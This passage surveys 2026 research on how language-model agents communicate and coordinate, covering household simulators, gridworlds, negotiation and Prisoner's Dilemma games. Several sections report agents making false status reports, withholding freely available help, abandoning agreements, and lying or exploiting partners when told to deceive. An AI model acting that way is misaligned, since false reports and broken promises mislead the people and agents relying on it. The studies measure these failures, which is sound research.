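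Chirra and colleagues obtained much better results by having language models write and test programs that play the games. They told the models that the programs should work well with unfamiliar partners, but the models could test them only in self-play. In the six kitchens, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged between 130 and 218 when paired with programs from its other runs. GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.3 in the same version of Yokai. Programs by different models also worked together better than agents from separate runs of any earlier method.

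These programs may have more in common with each other than separately trained neural networks do, because the language models that wrote them learned from much of the same human writing. But remembered solutions are unlikely to explain the results, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchen layouts and its programs still outperformed the earlier methods.

Designers who can agree on a code beforehand can avoid much of the problem. Chirra and colleagues paired programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 with a Hanabi bot that follows conventions popular among human players. The programs averaged 14.87 points when the model had no description of the conventions and 20.25 when it had one, close to the 21.05 that the bot scored with a copy of itself.

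## Do the findings hold for agents built on language models?

Agents built on language models already share a language, so they don't have to invent a protocol. Most also aren't trained on the task, and work from a prompt containing instructions and a record of what has happened so far. A message penalty therefore cannot stop them from learning to talk, though it stopped many speakers in the mazes of Kalinowska and colleagues. They still have to decide when to speak and whether to believe what they hear.

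Free messages greatly helped language-model agents in several games where they mainly had to agree on a choice. Results from simulated homes are more mixed. Agents that chose carefully when to speak did better than agents that talked a lot, but in one experiment silent agents did best. No published experiment appears to have varied only whether sending a message uses up a step.

### Weighing a message against a move

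In *From Assumptions to Actions*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of agents on two household tasks. In C-WAH, the pair must find three to five objects and put them in the right place, such as groceries in the fridge. In TDW-MAT, the pair must carry ten objects to a goal. Each agent sees only its surroundings. At each step, it can either act physically or send a message that arrives one step later, so communication is situated.

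Their planner, PCE, prompts a language model in three stages. The model first gives a reason for each available action, such as checking a cabinet because the cupcake may be inside. It then arranges the assumptions behind these reasons in a tree of true-or-false branches, usually up to three levels deep, and assigns a physical action or a message to the end of each branch. Finally, it scores each of these actions:

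score = likelihood × gain − λ × cost.

The likelihood is the model's estimate of the probability that the assumptions on that branch are true, and the gain is its estimate of how much the action would help if they are. The cost of a move depends on its distance, and the cost of a message depends on its length. The weight λ is normally 1.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the cupcake is in the living room. If going there has a gain of 0.9 and a cost of 0.3, that action scores 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.06. Asking the partner, with a likelihood of 0.6, a gain of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, scores 0.2, so the agent asks. If the chance for the living room were 0.7, going there would score 0.33 and the agent would go without asking.

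The table compares PCE with four planners that talk more, all using the model GPT-4o mini.

| Planner | C-WAH: steps to finish | C-WAH: messages | TDW-MAT: objects delivered | TDW-MAT: messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCE | 42.8 | 1.7 | 87.5% | 3.6 |
| REVECA | 46.8 | 6.0 | 81.3% | 43.8 |
| CoELA | 60.4 | 9.9 | 62.5% | 13.3 |
| CaPo | 60.8 | 8.7 | 73.3% | 70.8 |
| CoTS | 64.0 | 10.2 | 75.0% | 108.9 |

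PCE also did best with two other language models. But the planners differ in much more than how often they send messages, so these results cannot show that sending fewer messages caused the improvement. With one of the other models, PCE sent slightly more messages than CoELA in TDW-MAT (13.8 compared with 11.6) and still delivered 81 per cent of the objects, while CoELA delivered 55 per cent.

Seo and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of talk by restricting PCE in C-WAH. A version that could not send messages finished in 45.4 steps, while one that asked every useful question before acting took 46.7 steps and sent 4.8 messages. The silent version was 15 steps faster than CoELA, so most of PCE's 18-step lead over CoELA must come from better planning. Well-chosen messages saved fewer than three further steps, and C-WAH has only ten episodes.

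Twelve people also worked with the agent in C-WAH. They finished in an average of 72.4 steps when the agent chose when to speak, 75.7 when it was silent, and 114.3 when it had to send a message before every physical action. They trusted the selective agent more than the silent one, whose intentions they found hard to read. Several complained that constant messages interrupted their work.

### Free and costed messages in the same household

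*Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing cheap talk with situated messages. The study used PARTNR, a set of household tasks for a simulated robot and humanoid that start in different rooms. Only the humanoid can clean, fill or switch on objects. In the costed condition, an agent that sent a message could not also act at that decision. In the free condition, every response contained an action and could also contain a message. In Cope and McBurney's terms, the costed agents chose from the union of the sets of actions and messages, and the free agents chose from their product.

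These are the results with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Condition | Success rate | Turns of dialogue per episode | Joint decisions where both agents chose the same action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 70.6% | 0 | 94.1% |
| Costed messages | 52.9% | 3.8 | 1.5% |
| Free messages | 41.2% | 13.4 | 22.4% |

Talking greatly reduced duplicated effort, yet the agents completed fewer tasks. Duplication may have done little harm because each episode allowed 10,000 simulator steps. Costly messages also lowered the success rate of the two other models tested, by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 for Mistral Large.

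The content of the messages seems to have been the main problem. About two thirds of the objects and places that agents named were ones neither agent had yet seen. Some of these mentions were probably of things they still had to find, but others were false reports. In one episode with free messages, the robot falsely announced at the first step that it had moved a kettle to the entryway. The humanoid reported that it couldn't find the kettle, but then confirmed that the job was done. When the robot later said that it was still looking, the humanoid contradicted it. The pair completed none of the task, whereas silent agents had completed 83 per cent of it.

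Agents with free messages also repeated nearly identical status updates, which agents that lost a turn for each message rarely did. Losing a turn may therefore discourage useless messages even when agents do not learn from reward. The loss was tiny. In one transcript from the lost-turn condition, an agent sent two messages only three simulator steps apart.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of this cost, because the free condition also used a different response format and a prompt that encouraged agents to treat messages as a normal part of each response. The sample size is also unclear. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür say the comparison covered 80 episodes, but a success rate of 70.6 per cent is impossible with 80 episodes, since 56 successes would give 70.0 per cent and 57 would give 71.3 per cent. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer false reports.

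In *MECoBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, in another household simulator where agents could send free messages before each action. Removing the messages consistently lowered performance, especially in larger teams and in tasks where each agent could enter only some of the rooms and had to hand objects over.

Two features of the set-up may help explain the difference. The agents received a list of likely object locations at the start, so they had less reason to guess. Pairs that could work in parallel had only 30 steps each, so duplicated effort mattered more. Specific requests, such as asking a partner to pick up a particular object, were associated with success rates 12 to 13 percentage points higher. Questions about a partner's state or location were associated with lower success rates, probably because agents asked more of them when a task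 was difficult.

### Selective messages in a gridworld

In Chu, Yu and colleagues' *MASBench* (2026), teams of four to eight agents collect resources on a grid of 15 by 15 or 18 by 18 cells and carry them to warehouses. Each agent sees only the area around it. Agents act first and may then send a message to one teammate, so sending a message does not use up a step. The table shows average scores as a percentage of a reference score for each map. All the agents had a memory of what they had seen.

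| Model | No messages | Messages to a random teammate | Agent decides whether and whom to message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25.8 | 26.3 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 50.1 | 54.2 | 59.0 |
| Qwen-Plus | 53.4 | 53.2 | 59.8 |

Agents that decided for themselves scored higher and used 28 to 36 per cent fewer tokens, the units of text that language models produce, without any penalty for sending messages. Part of the improvement may come from choosing the right teammate, which the random senders could not do.

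This gridworld would suit the missing experiment on step costs. The designer could change only whether sending a message replaces the agent's action for that round, and keep the message format and the rest of the prompt the same. The prompt would have to explain this rule, because agents that do not learn from reward might otherwise ignore the lost action.

### Free help that agents withhold

Agents don't always send useful messages, even when sending them is free. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents tasks that required information from one another. There was no map, and agents could request and send information without limit. They were instructed in the prompt to maximise the group's total revenue, but helping another agent did not raise an agent's own revenue.

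The researchers compared each team with a scripted team that always asked for what it needed and always answered. Teams using OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent as many tasks as the scripted team, compared with 50 per cent for the weaker o3-mini and 79 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

To find out why, they automated one side of the exchange at a time. The o3 teams reached 95 per cent of the scripted team's total when a program answered every request, but 15 per cent when the program made the requests and the agents only had to answer them. The o3 agents could therefore do the tasks but often failed to share information. A small bonus for each truthful answer helped models with this problem. Eccles and colleagues also improved results by rewarding informative speakers, but their agents did not yet have a shared code for communicating. The language-model agents already knew how to answer.

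### Free talk when interests conflict

The experiments on conflict are not spatial, so a message cannot take the place of a move. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studies a negotiation between two agents who share a supply of resources. Each agent has three private projects that need different amounts of these resources. The agents can send up to five free messages each, then choose their purchases separately. If they ask for more of any resource than exists, both earn nothing that round.

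The researchers varied the conflict by changing how much the pair could earn together, as a share of what the two could earn if each had the whole supply. They measured joint efficiency, the reward the pair earned divided by the most it could have earned.

| Best joint reward as a share of the two separate maximums | Efficiency without talk | Efficiency with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (most conflict) | 18.0% | 63.2% |
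| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| 1.0 (no conflict) | 56.8% | 87.2% |

The no-talk baseline is small, with four games for each combination of model, conflict level and partner arrangement, and each model played only with a copy of itself. The differences are still large. Cheap-talk symbols had not helped the self-interested agents in Cao and colleagues' study, but those agents had to invent the symbols' meanings.

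Much of the gain came from pairs avoiding requests that exceeded the supply, which was bad for both agents. At the highest level of conflict, pairs stayed within the supply in 21.8 per cent of rounds without talk and 69.5 per cent with it. Talking added fairly little once a pair stayed within the supply, since dividing efficiency by these shares gives about 83 per cent without talk and 91 per cent with it. Cheap talk can thus help agents with conflicting interests when the rules also give them a strong common interest.

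The agents still failed often, although each model could find the best joint plan when it worked alone with full information. Some pairs agreed on a division and then broke the agreement. The researchers used another language model to label the conversations, and it found abandoned agreements in 41.7 per cent of the rounds where demand exceeded supply. Other pairs divided a resource equally when an unequal split would have earned more, or repeated a mediocre plan from the previous round.

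In a test with GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, telling both agents about each other's projects raised efficiency from 79.6 to 85.3 per cent, but the share of rounds with abandoned agreements barely fell, from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent. Binding messages, like the proposals that Cao and colleagues tested, would address abandoned agreements more directly.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* covers four repeated two-player matrix games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. Four fairly small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played ten rounds with or without a free one-sentence message before each choice. Agents switched actions between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Of 96 combinations of model, game and framing, 71 became significantly more stable with messages and five became less stable.

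With messages, agents also chose the mutually beneficial action more often, by 18 to 23 percentage points depending on the game, and earned more. Less switching alone would not show more cooperation, because an agent that always defects never switches. Most of the fall in switching came from two models, Qwen and Granite, which without messages switched in more than 90 per cent of rounds, even in a game where one action was always better. For these models, messages may have corrected odd behaviour more than they resolved a conflict.

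More cooperation can also leave agents worse off. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) found that a one-word message raised cooperation in a four-player Stag Hunt from 0 to 96.7 per cent. They also tested a public goods game, in which players contribute tokens to a shared pot and can pay to punish one another. When the game multiplied contributions by 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the multiplier was 4, every agent contributed fully and payoffs rose slightly.

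### When agents should believe a promise

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, argue that communication amplifies an agent's existing disposition. They instructed copies of one model, Gemma-3-12B, to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive. The agents played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a 10 per cent chance each round that an agent's action would differ from the one it chose. An agent therefore couldn't be sure whether its partner had defected on purpose.

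Messages from neutral and benevolent agents conveyed roughly half a bit of information about their next action, and those agents almost always kept their promises to cooperate. Deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, and their messages conveyed only 0.02 bits. Honest messages helped pairs recover from accidents. After both players had defected, a neutral agent returned to cooperation 22 per cent of the time with messages and 9 per cent without them.

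In the two-player game, a victim can stop cooperating with a partner that lies. This is harder in the four-player game, which resembles Cleanup without the map. In each round, an agent either harvests apples or cleans. When one deceptive agent played with three benevolent ones, allowing messages raised the deceptive agent's earnings from 3.76 to 7.13 per round and lowered each benevolent agent's from 2.14 to 1.38. The group's total rose slightly, from 10.18 to 11.27, so an experimenter who looked only at the total would have missed the exploitation.

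The deceptive agents were following instructions, so these results do not show how often language models deceive one another without being told to. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) compares different models in a group game. Average cooperation rose from 59 per cent without communication to 92 per cent when agents could speak publicly. Qwen reached only 62 per cent even with full communication, and it sometimes lied while defecting. With private messages alone, average cooperation was 70 per cent, and Gemini cooperated less than it did with no messages.

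A single unreliable speaker can also undo the benefit of cheap talk. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), one agent that always broke its word eliminated group cooperation in a coordination game. Many of the other agents detected the betrayal but kept cooperating.
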